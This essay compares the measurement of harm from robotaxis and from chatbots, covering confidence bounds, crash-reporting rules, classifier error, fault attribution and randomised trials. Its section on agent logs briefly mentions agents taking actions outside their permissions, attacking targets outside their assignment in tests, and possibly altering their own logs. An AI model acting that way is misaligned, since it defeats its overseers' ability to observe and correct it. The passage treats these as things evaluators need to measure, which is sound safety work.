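By the rule of three behind Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures, the number of harm-free trials needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the limit on the rate of harm. For a limit of one per million, each kind of use needs 3 million harm-free trials, so fifty kinds would need 150 million. Fifty is realistic, since OpenAI's classifier for the study of new users sorts messages into 53 categories.

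The 150 million trials are a minimum, for two reasons. First, a use with a harm rate exactly at the limit has a one in twenty chance of passing a 95% test, so with fifty tests a few bad uses could pass. Being 95% sure about all fifty at once takes about 6.9 million trials for each, or 345 million in total. Second, safe uses often fail a test that allows no harm. If the true rate for every use were one in ten million, a tenth of the limit, about 13 of the 50 would still show at least one harm in 3 million trials and would need more testing.

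An evaluator who only wants the overall rate of harm doesn't need most of this. A random sample of 3 million real conversations reflects the natural mix of uses, and if none of them led to harm, the overall rate for that mix is probably below one per million. Breadth doesn't increase the testing needed for this estimate, but it does increase the testing needed for a claim that will still be true after the mix changes. Zhao describes a middle course, in which evaluators test riskier requests more often than they occur in real use, then correct for the difference when they calculate the rate.

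### Is there ever too little use?

Compared with how much people use a large chatbot, 150 million trials is tiny. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 rate of more than 2.5 billion messages a day, users send 150 million in under an hour and a half. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so they would need about nine months to drive 150 million.

However, messages are a poor unit of use. Zhao points out that resolving one billing dispute may take several exchanges, and that dependent observations carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Ten messages from one worried patient are closer to one trial than to ten. But even if evaluators counted every ten messages as one trial, ChatGPT's users would generate 150 million trials in about 14 hours.

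These times assume that use is spread evenly over the fifty categories, which it isn't. Rare uses take longer.

| Share of messages | Messages a day | Time to collect 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% (relationships and personal reflection) | 48 million | 1.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2.5 million | 29 hours |
| 0.001% | 25,000 | 4 months |
| One in a million | 2,500 | 3.3 years |

*Based on 2.5 billion messages a day and counting each message as one trial.*

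Comparisons of crash rates between self-driving cars and human drivers usually have too little data on the self-driving cars. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, so the human rate is known fairly precisely. Waymo explains that the size of the human group hardly matters beyond a certain point. Its cars had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, and the difference from the human rate would have been statistically significant even if the human figure had come from only 10 million miles. The comparison is limited by the number of crashes in Waymo's own, much smaller record. Atlanta was left out of the comparisons through December 2025 because the cars had driven too little there, but it was included in the figures through June 2026, with 8.6 million miles. Each new city needs its own miles, just as each new use of a chatbot needs its own conversations, but the conversations accumulate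 much faster.

Evaluators can still have too little real use to draw on, most obviously before release, when there is none and they have to create every trial themselves. The Singapore government's pilot ran about 35,000 prompts on two chatbots, and 150 million is more than 4,000 times that number. Breadth is therefore a much bigger obstacle for a developer deciding whether to release a general assistant than for someone reviewing its record a year later.

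Small products are also short of data. A company's support bot that handles 10,000 conversations a day would take 300 days to reach 3 million, and by then the company would probably have changed the model. If the bot's conversations were split equally among fifty uses, collecting 3 million for each would take about 41 years. A narrow purpose helps such a company a great deal, because all its conversations can count towards the same rate.

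### New uses and unclear stakes

The list of uses may also have no end. New ones keep appearing because adding one only requires writing a prompt. Relins and Birks think that evidence about narrow tools carried over from one user to the next because the task was stable. Face-matching systems all do roughly the same job, so a finding about one police force's system was useful to another force considering a similar one. They argue that findings about general-purpose AI transfer poorly, so each organisation has to produce its own evidence while already using the system.

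The breadth of tasks matters less for the overall rate of harm than it might seem. If a use doesn't appear at all in a random sample of a million messages, its share is probably below three in a million. Even if one in a hundred of those uses caused harm, they would probably add at most 0.03 harms per million messages. A new use has little effect on the overall rate until it is common, and by then there is data on it. But nobody can say how risky a new kind of question is for the person asking it, even if the overall rate is low.

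Relins and Birks point out that the risk of a use can depend on where the text goes next, which an evaluator can't tell from the prompt or the answer. A summary of an incident looks like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may read it when deciding whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. Even with a perfect classifier of topics, an evaluator could therefore put the summary among the ordinary 99%. This is a bigger problem for testing risky uses separately than for measuring the overall rate of harm, which needs no categories as long as somebody records the harms.

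Their proposed remedy suggests that breadth is not an absolute barrier. They want police forces to stop deploying general-purpose AI until there are evaluation methods and findings for specific policing tasks, a standard they call "concrete and achievable". If evaluators can validate the system one task at a time, breadth multiplies the work but doesn't make validation impossible. This fits with their view that a specialised tool inherits its model's problems, if they mean only that the tool needs testing in its own setting. But a harm rate depends on the service and the people who use it, so the model has no single rate for the tool to inherit.

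Zhao disagrees with them about how different language models are from earlier software. He thinks the concepts of reliability engineering should stay the same, but the modelling becomes much harder because several problems that earlier systems had separately now arise together. But his paper is a research agenda, and he says nobody has yet validated the whole method.

### Can unlike harms be added?

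A broad system can also cause more kinds of harm. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, consider a household robot that could cook, clean, do repairs and look after a relative. Safety in robotics has traditionally meant avoiding physical states that engineers can describe mathematically, such as collisions or excessive force. A household robot must also know not to hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or leave a blanket on a heater. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such rules. They also describe other kinds of harm, including rude gestures, obeying a malicious user, and filming people at home, as a Roomba vacuum cleaner did in 2020 when it recorded a woman on the toilet.

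Some of these hazards are new causes of old harms. An infant choking on a blueberry is an injury even if nobody wrote a rule about blueberries, so it can be counted in an injury rate, like a crash. The filming can't be counted there because nobody was physically hurt. Breadth also makes prevention harder. Waymo can check each planned path against physical limits and traffic law, but Sinha and colleagues think a guardrail for a generalist robot may need to assess safety across the full range of the robot's tasks. Most of the robots they discuss don't exist yet, so they have no harm rates, but they call for measuring safety separately by severity.

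Crash statistics already need that separation. The overall injury rate counts a bruise and a death equally, and only about three of the roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's record to June 2026 were serious, so the rate almost entirely reflects minor injuries. It also hides differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where the benchmark predicts 404, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where it predicts 169. Front-to-rear crashes are about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* explains that a type of crash whose rate falls by more than the total also falls as a share of all crashes, so the share of front-to-rear crashes can be larger even though there are fewer of them.

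Safety researchers handle differences in severity by publishing several rates instead of one. Waymo reports serious injuries, airbag deployments and injuries of any kind separately, and does better than the human benchmark on all three. Its cars come out ahead however the three are weighted, so nobody has to decide how many minor injuries equal a serious one.

Weights become necessary when the results conflict. Imagine that, for every million conversations, one chatbot causes 10 costly tax errors and 1 missed heart attack, while another causes 60 tax errors and 0.5 missed heart attacks. If a missed heart attack is as bad as 50 tax errors, the first chatbot has a harm score of 60 and the second has 85, so the first is safer. If it is as bad as 200 tax errors, the scores are 210 and 160, so the second is safer. The ranking changes at 100 tax errors. The same conflict could arise between two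 robotaxi companies if one had more minor crashes and the other more deaths. Conflicts are more likely with chatbots because two products can differ on more kinds of harm. People also agree less about how to rank those harms. Almost everyone thinks a death is worse than a sprain, but they will disagree about whether a biased summary is worse than a leaked secret.

Harms that are both very rare and very large are the hardest to capture in a rate. A crash can injure only the people near it, so the worst crash in a fleet's record is not thousands of times worse than an ordinary fatal one. A general assistant answers questions about chemistry, computer security and much else, and a single misuse could outweigh every other harm in its record. If a chatbot goes a whole year without contributing to a catastrophe, the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below three a year at that level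 of use, even if people sent it billions of messages. That limit is far too high to show that the chatbot is safe, so developers have to rely on evidence from before release for harms of this kind.

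## Are harms from AI use harder to observe than crashes?

The calculations about breadth assumed that somebody records every harm. Whether anybody does depends on observability, which has three parts: detection (someone notices the event), classification (observers agree on what it was) and exposure (someone knows how much use could have led to it). Driving does well on detection but less well on classification, and outside Waymo there is little public information about exposure.

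### What companies must report about crashes

A driverless car carries cameras, other sensors and a data link, so its operator usually learns of an impact and can describe it. American regulation then requires the operator to report it. The current rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, sets out its requirements. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or it hit the other vehicle. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't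 avoid reporting by handing control to a person just before a crash.

The duty to report a crash begins when the company hears of it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the claim. NHTSA also checks police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints to see whether companies have left anything out. Very serious crashes would be hard to hide. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and assumed none had occurred, because a death involving a driverless car would have attracted a lot of press attention.

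Classification is less consistent. NHTSA found that companies had sometimes reported driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise, as automated driving systems (ADS), and vice versa. Companies also describe similar arrangements differently. In the federal files, Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Counting only the "none" entries for 2021 to 2024 would give 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Companies had redacted part or, in some cases, all of nearly every crash description that Teoh and colleagues read. IIHS (2026) complained in a letter to NHTSA that "minor damage" sometimes seemed to mean a scratched bumper and sometimes a broken rear windscreen.

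The order doesn't ask for miles at all. A company must report its crashes but can keep its mileage to itself, and most do, which is why IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo. The counts alone would have misled. By Teoh and colleagues' count, Waymo's driverless cars had 16 police-reportable crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but their rate per mile fell by a third. Cruise's driverless cars had 38 such crashes in 2023, more than twice Waymo's number, and the federal data give no way of telling whether Cruise drove worse or just drove more. (An earlier study did estimate a crash rate for Cruise in San Francisco, so some mileage came out by other routes.)

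In April, IIHS asked NHTSA to require every fleet to report its monthly mileage by location. NHTSA declined in May. It said the order is meant to give early warning of defects and is not at present a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It also said it could ask for mileage when investigating a particular company. This makes sense for an agency looking for defects, but it leaves the public unable to compare fleets.

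Other ways to get the same data are uncertain. In June NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary safety and transparency programme for automated vehicles (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A planned rule on the Office of Management and Budget's list would identify metrics for tracking ADS safety, starting with a request for public comment. The industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, and Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements, but legislation has stalled in Congress, according to Axios. Waymo already publishes its mileage, so a rule requiring its competitors to do the same would place little extra burden on it.

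### Is observability a fact about driving or about the rules?

A collision leaves dents and sometimes an injured person, and often another driver wants compensation, so regulators have evidence to collect. Near misses leave no such evidence, and NHTSA refused to add them to its crash-reporting order because of the extra work for companies.

Human drivers' crashes are just as physical as Waymo's, but over half of them never reach the police. IIHS thinks robotaxi companies report more completely because breaking the reporting rule would put their business at risk, while a private driver may keep quiet to avoid a higher insurance premium. Crashes become visible when someone can record them and has a reason to report them.

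Robotaxi operators know how far their cars have driven and could publish the figures if a regulator required it, so the gap in mileage data is not inherent to driving.

Crash data can also partly fill this gap by providing an estimate of exposure. In a rear-end collision between two cars, one strikes the other. How often a car is struck depends largely on how much it is on the road, so that count can stand in for its mileage. Among human drivers, the ratio of striking to struck is exactly one, since every such crash has one of each. For driverless cars, Jang estimated a ratio of 0.121, or about 12 crashes in which the driverless car struck another car for every 100 in which it was struck. The IIHS counts for Waymo are similar, with 2 striking and 13 struck.

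This method works for companies that publish nothing, although without Waymo the sample is so small that the ratio could be anywhere from zero to 0.45. It also favours automated cars if they brake abruptly, because other cars will run into them more often, which would make them look better by this measure. For minor crashes, the current federal order would also distort the ratio, because companies must still report low-damage collisions in which the automated car hit another vehicle, but no longer those in which another vehicle hit the automated car. Jang's ratio is unaffected because it uses only more serious crashes, up to 2024.

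### Estimating how many conversations show signs of crisis

The developer of a chatbot has the opposite difficulty. It knows its exposure very well, since every message passes through its computers, but it struggles to find the harmful events among them. (Models that people download and run on their own machines are an exception, because nobody counts those messages.)

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of three kinds of trouble, which is an example of how much a developer can observe.

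| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

*For suicide, the figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages includes implicit ones and suicidal thoughts.*

These shares are tiny, but ChatGPT's consumer accounts sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and 0.05% of that is 1.3 million a day.

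To get numbers like these, a developer first writes a detailed guide to what counts as a sign. A classifier, a program that is often itself a language model, then applies the guide to more conversations than people could read. Finally, people check a sample of the classifier's decisions.

The classifier causes most of the trouble, because crises are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations really contain signs of a crisis. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of all the others (its specificity). This is how it would sort a million conversations:

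| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of crisis | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No signs | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 1.09% of conversations, eleven times the true share, and only 8% of those are real cases. A developer that published the raw figure would mostly be reporting false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has it, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms because a stricter classifier would miss too many real cases.

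Someone who knew the classifier's error rates exactly could correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is correct. But the two numbers in the numerator are nearly equal, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity is enough to make the estimate useless. If the developer believed specificity was 99% and it was really 98.9%, the formula would give 0.21%, about twice the true share. If it was really 99.1%, the formula would give a negative share. Measuring specificity that precisely takes a great many hand-labelled conversations.

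The raw figure also shows change poorly. If the true share of crisis conversations doubled to 0.2%, the flagged share would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a slight shift in how people phrase things.

Human review helps a good deal. If reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged conversations, chosen at random, they would confirm about 83. Scaled up to all 10,890, that gives a usable estimate of about 900 real cases, plus or minus roughly 190, provided the reviewers agree with one another. Finding the cases that the classifier missed takes much more reading. There are 100 of them among 989,110 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 on average to find one. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports real misses, in which some content got past the company's blocking because its classifier underestimated how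 severe it was.

Detecting the rarer signs requires very high specificity. If signs appear in 0.05% of messages and a classifier has 90% sensitivity, its false flags outnumber its correct ones unless its specificity is above about 99.95%. For psychosis or mania, with signs in 0.01% of messages, the threshold is about 99.99%. Counting people instead of messages makes the problem worse. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in a thousand, someone who sends 50 messages in a week has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), assuming the errors are independent. That is more than thirty times OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for users with explicit signs of suicidal planning, so OpenAI's figure can't come from simply counting every user such a classifier flags.

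OpenAI calls these numbers its best current estimates, says they may change materially, and warns that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. Crash statistics are also hard to compare over time, though less so, because NHTSA's new damage threshold will reduce the number of reports even if the cars crash as often as before.

Experts also disagree about how to classify what they see. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses in serious mental health situations for OpenAI, and agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The clinicians were judging ChatGPT's replies, which is probably harder than judging whether a user mentioned suicide, so their disagreement matters more for counting bad replies than for the table of signs. The IIHS researchers also had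 to settle some of their codings by discussion, and put about as many crashes under "maybe" as under "yes", but they were classifying crashes that a company had already reported.

### Signs in a conversation and events in a life

Even a classifier that perfectly identified worrying conversations would not measure the rate of harm, because the harm happens later and elsewhere, and the developer seldom hears about it. A person who types that they want to die may be in danger, may be writing a character's lines, or may call a friend and be safe by the evening, and the conversation doesn't show which. Someone else may give no sign and come to harm that night.

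A robotaxi, by contrast, is there when the injury happens. Its operator may not learn of a sore neck that turns up the next day, but it has the time, place and force of the impact, and often a police officer or an insurer gets involved. OpenAI is in roughly the position of an operator that has only a recording of what its passengers said during the ride.

OpenAI therefore measures how its own product behaves. It estimates that a new model and extra safeguards cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%. In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated grader found that 91% of the new version's replies met the guidelines, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI cautions that it chose these conversations to be hard, so their error rates don't describe ordinary use. Like counts of how often a car runs a red light, these measurements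 are useful and probably related to how many people get hurt, but they can't be converted into a number of injuries.

Researchers could try to measure the connection. They could recruit volunteers who agree to share both their conversations and their medical records, and then see what happened to those who showed signs of distress. They would need a lot of volunteers, because the outcomes are rare, and people in crisis may be less likely to sign up. Still, the obstacles are mostly consent, money and privacy law, which are matters of choice in much the same way as unpublished mileage. (Whether the chatbot had any part in what happened is a further problem.)

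Some harms would stay hidden under any reporting rule, because the victim never finds out. If a manager rejects a job applicant after reading a chatbot's slanted summary of her CV, she sees no sign of the harm. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad tax advice may learn of the mistake from an auditor three years later, or may overpay every year and never know. Crashes seldom go unnoticed by everyone involved, so this difference between driving and chatbot use comes from the activities themselves.

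### Agents leave logs

An AI agent that runs commands, edits files or contacts other machines is easier to observe than a chatbot that gives advice, because the computer running it can log each action. An evaluator can give the agent a task and a list of what it may touch, run the task 1,000 times, and count the runs in which the agent went outside the list. A program can do much of the comparing, and the number of runs is the exposure. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a test of this kind, giving the share of simulated runs in which a model attacked targets outside its assignment.

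When an agent's actions are logged, the difficulty shifts from observing them to classifying them. Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy up a project, and it deletes the old backups. The log records the deletion, but not whether the user would have approved. Written permissions make unauthorised actions easier to count, much as an operational design domain (ODD) makes it clear when a car has gone somewhere it shouldn't. But an unauthorised action doesn't always cause harm, just as a car can drift into the oncoming lane of an empty road without hurting anybody.

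Logs also cover only the machines that somebody monitors. If an agent emails a customer, the log holds the email but not what the customer did next. An agent with wide enough access could alter the log, so evaluators have to keep it somewhere the agent can't write to. A test designed to tempt an agent gives a failure rate for agents under temptation, just as Microsoft's simulated users gave a failure rate for chatbots under attack. A failure rate for ordinary use would have to come from companies that deploy agents, and they would have to be willing to check their logs and publish what they found.

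### Finding harms without a rate

Medicine has long looked for harms using incomplete records. Manufacturers, health workers and patients report suspected side effects to a regulator's database. These reports don't give a dependable rate, because nobody knows what share of cases goes unreported or, for many drugs, exactly how many people took them. They can still point to a problem, as they did with heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Weidinger and colleagues give another example, in which reports to an American database of medical device failures showed that some devices worked less well for some racial groups, which led to official guidance on who should take part in trials.

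One way to find such signals is to compare the mix of reports. Suppose heart inflammation appears in 5% of the reports about one drug and in 0.5% of the reports about all other drugs. The tenfold difference is a reason to investigate even if nobody knows how many people took any of them. Jang's comparison of crash types uses the same logic. The method can mislead, since news coverage of a side effect prompts more people to report it. A short list of reports also never shows that a product is safe, which takes a proper study with a count of patients.

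NHTSA's order works in this way too. According to NHTSA, reports of crashes with driver-assistance systems have prompted or informed numerous investigations, without any mileage data. A similar database for chatbots might show that one product attracted an unusual share of complaints about self-harm. But a doctor who diagnoses heart inflammation usually knows or can ask whether the patient had a vaccine, while a doctor who treats someone after a crisis may not think to ask about a chatbot, and the patient may not think to mention it.

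The AI laws now in force require developers, not doctors or users, to report incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law's definition of such an incident centres on catastrophic harm, stolen models and loss of control, so it would almost certainly exclude a wrong answer about a drug dose that put one person in hospital.

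No equivalent federal law exists yet. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, would require companies that train the largest models to report safety incidents and submit to outside review. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that one sponsor hopes for a committee hearing in November, and that the other's office expects the bill to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

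Neither the European law nor the Californian one requires developers to publish usage figures alongside the incidents they report. This would be easy to fix, because developers already count messages. Reported incidents per billion messages would understate the true rate, perhaps by a lot, because developers would never learn of most cases. As with robotaxis, this rate would also penalise whichever company looked hardest for its own failures, unless the law specified how thoroughly every company had to look.

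## Does a longer causal chain make AI harms unmeasurable?

A crash caused by a car running a red light happens within seconds, but the harm from a chatbot's bad advice depends on what a person decides to do with it, sometimes months later. If a runner follows a chatbot's training plan, skips rest days, ignores a friend's warning and injures a knee in the tenth week, nobody can say how much of the injury came from the plan. Causal distance, meaning the steps, human decisions and time between what a system does and the harm, is clearly greater for advice than for driving. But this difference doesn't explain why AI harms lack rates, because crash studies don't get their rates by tracing causes.

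### Involvement and fault

Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts crashes regardless of fault, which the company says is a legal determination. The IIHS study likewise counted every police-reportable crash involving a Waymo car.

Other road users seem to have caused most of those crashes. For *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, an Understanding AI reporter read the federal reports of all 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Four involved no driving mistake. In one, a front wheel came off, and in the other three a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. The reporter attributed 37 of the remaining 41 mostly or completely to other road users. In 24 of those 37, the Waymo wasn't moving.

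The last four were harder to judge. Three were sideswipes by vehicles squeezing past a stopped Waymo. In the fourth, a Waymo braked hard for a cat, and several cars hit the Waymo and each other. A follow-up, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), covered 78 crashes over the next seven months. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Fault was mixed or unclear in four of the 78.

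These reviews rely on descriptions that Waymo wrote, which could bias them in its favour. Teoh and colleagues used the same kind of reports and judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in five of 64 driverless crashes, and marked another five "maybe".

A crash rate based on fault would vary much more from judge to judge than one based on involvement. Of the 45 crashes in the 2025 review, only the one involving a lost wheel was clearly Waymo's responsibility, but a strict judge could also blame Waymo for the three involving opened doors and the four unclear cases. The number of crashes attributed to Waymo could range from one to eight, while anyone who applies the same severity rule will count 45 involvements.

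Some crashes also have long causal chains. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, and four vehicles drove around it. After more than two minutes, an SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the company's comparison doesn't include this crash.

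### How the comparison group deals with fault

Human drivers also get hit from behind while waiting at traffic lights, and the human benchmark includes those crashes. If other people ran into Waymos exactly as often as they run into everyone else, these crashes would add the same amount to both rates. Any difference between the rates would then come from replacing a human driver with a Waymo, and measuring it doesn't require deciding who caused each crash.

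Counting only the crashes a driver caused would also miss part of the benefit of good driving, because a careful driver avoids some crashes that others start. Waymo says it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. In the company's own simulations, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

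The ratio of striking to struck cars in rear-end crashes comes closer to measuring responsibility. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports a ratio of 0.121 for driverless cars and one for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for driverless cars is 0.05 to 0.23, and the estimate stays between 0.077 and 0.150 under other definitions of a reportable crash. This is strong evidence that driverless cars rarely run into the car in front.

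The ratio still doesn't measure fault, because "striking" describes only which car's front made contact. In the 2026 review, one Waymo was hit from behind after stopping for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. It counts as struck, although its own software may have caused the crash. To see whether such cases distort the ratio, Jang checked how often cars were stationary at impact. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were stationary 52% of the time and human-driven cars 65%, so there was no sign of unusual stopping. But this check would miss a car that brakes sharply and is hit while still slowing down.

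### Randomisation

The same reasoning applies to advice. If two groups of runners are similar except that one uses a chatbot for training plans, and that group gets hurt more often, researchers can detect the harm without tracing any one knee injury to a plan. The hard part is finding similar groups, because people who use chatbots differ from those who don't.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) shows the problem. It followed chatbot users over time and found that sustained use of an AI companion predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But people whose social lives are already shrinking may be the ones who keep using a companion, so the use could be a symptom rather than a cause. Heavier users were also more likely to still be using chatbots at follow-up, so the remaining participants differed from those who had stopped.

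Randomisation deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the product. The two groups differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. The length of the causal chain doesn't matter for the comparison, because the result includes whatever people do with the advice, such as ignoring it, misreading it or asking a friend first.

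In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tried this with personal advice. They randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers surveyed about 95% of the participants on what they had done and how they felt.

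Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the control group, who had talked about hobbies. Without that comparison, the 75.6% could have been mistaken for a direct measure of the chatbot's influence. Advice also lowered well-being, but the difference from the control group had gone by the follow-up, so measuring people only on the day would have missed that the harm was temporary.

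Researchers can also randomly assign people to stop using a product. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had a group of ChatGPT users give it up for a time. They were less lonely than the comparison group, and the difference remained two weeks after the experiment ended among the 442 people who completed the later survey. Differences in how competent and independent people felt appeared only in that survey. Participants knew whether they had given up ChatGPT, which may have affected how they rated their own loneliness. Even so, the experiment measured a diffuse, slow effect of a general-purpose product.

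### Cancers that appear two years later

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a narrow AI product whose failures can take up to two years to show. In breast screening there, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, the AI sorted mammograms into those needing one reader and those needing two, and marked suspicious areas. If it wrongly sends a mammogram to a single reader who misses a tumour, the woman may find a lump a year later. Doctors call a cancer found between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, an interval cancer. Nobody can be sure whether a second reader would have caught a particular interval cancer.

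*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the result for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The ratio of the rates is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

The trial therefore doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the true effect could be an 18% increase. Its designers had decided in advance to accept the AI as close enough to standard reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. Readers using AI did catch more cancers (80.5%, compared with 73.8% without it), and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that the AI cut the radiologists'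 reading work by 44%.

However, the first women joined in April 2021 and the interval-cancer result did not appear until January 2026, so a hospital would have to wait years for an equivalent answer about this year's software.

### Harm through somebody else's actions

Some feared harms of general-purpose AI depend on a person who wants to do damage. For example, language models could give untrained people the laboratory skills to misuse biology. Researchers can't run a trial of the final harm, but they can test whether a model makes novices more capable.

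*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, some using language models and the rest only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of the internet group, a difference well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759). The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. An analysis added after the trial estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

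So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a large effect. By the usual formula, two groups of about 77 have an 80% chance of revealing a difference if the models raise completion from 6.6% to about 22%. The trial would probably have missed a smaller increase, even a doubling. It is good evidence that models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about whether they helped modestly.

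One of the people who ran the trial writes in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that most experts and forecasters had expected a larger effect. The author also explains why such trials are rare. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Its participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. The author thinks similar trials should run about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use on each new model, but acknowledges that this schedule makes sense only for releases that a company can tighten or withdraw afterwards.

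### How many people would it take?

Trials have trouble with rare outcomes. Suppose the yearly risk of some serious event is 1 in 100,000 without a chatbot, and researchers want to know whether using one doubles it. Call the risk without the chatbot λ. The researchers follow one group with the chatbot and one without, each for N person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). If the chatbot does double the risk, they expect λN events in the group without it and 2λN in the group with it, a gap of λN.

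Chance will make the observed gap larger or smaller than that. The variance of a count of rare, independent events equals its expected value, so the variance of the gap is λN + 2λN = 3λN, and its standard deviation is √(3λN). By convention, a gap counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of that, the expected gap must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.80 in all:

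λN = 2.80 × √(3λN), so λN = 2.80² × 3 ≈ 23.5.

With λ at 1 in 100,000, N is about 2.4 million person-years in each group. The researchers would then expect about 24 events without the chatbot and 47 with it. If the chatbot multiplies the risk by k, then N = 7.84 × (k + 1) / ((k − 1)² × λ).

| Yearly risk without the product | Person-years per group to detect a doubling | Person-years per group to detect a 20% rise |
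|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,400 | 43,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24,000 | 430,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 43 million |

*For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level.*

MASAI, a very large trial, followed about 53,000 women in each group for roughly two years, or about 106,000 person-years per group. It would have needed to be more than twenty times as large to detect a doubling of a 1-in-100,000 risk.

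These numbers depend on how rare the event is, not on the length of the causal chain. Road deaths are just as hard to measure, even though they follow from driving almost at once. At the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, detecting a doubling would take about 2.2 billion miles in each group being compared.

Causal distance does make harm harder to measure indirectly, by diluting the average effect. Suppose the chatbot doubles the risk only for the one user in ten who asks it about a certain subject and acts on the answer. Across all users the risk then rises by only 10%, and detecting that takes about 165 million person-years per group, 70 times as many as detecting a doubling for everyone. Every step at which some people ignore the advice, or a friend talks them out of it, shrinks the average effect further and increases the person-years needed. Researchers can partly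 offset this by recruiting only people who are likely to ask about that subject, if they can identify them beforehand.

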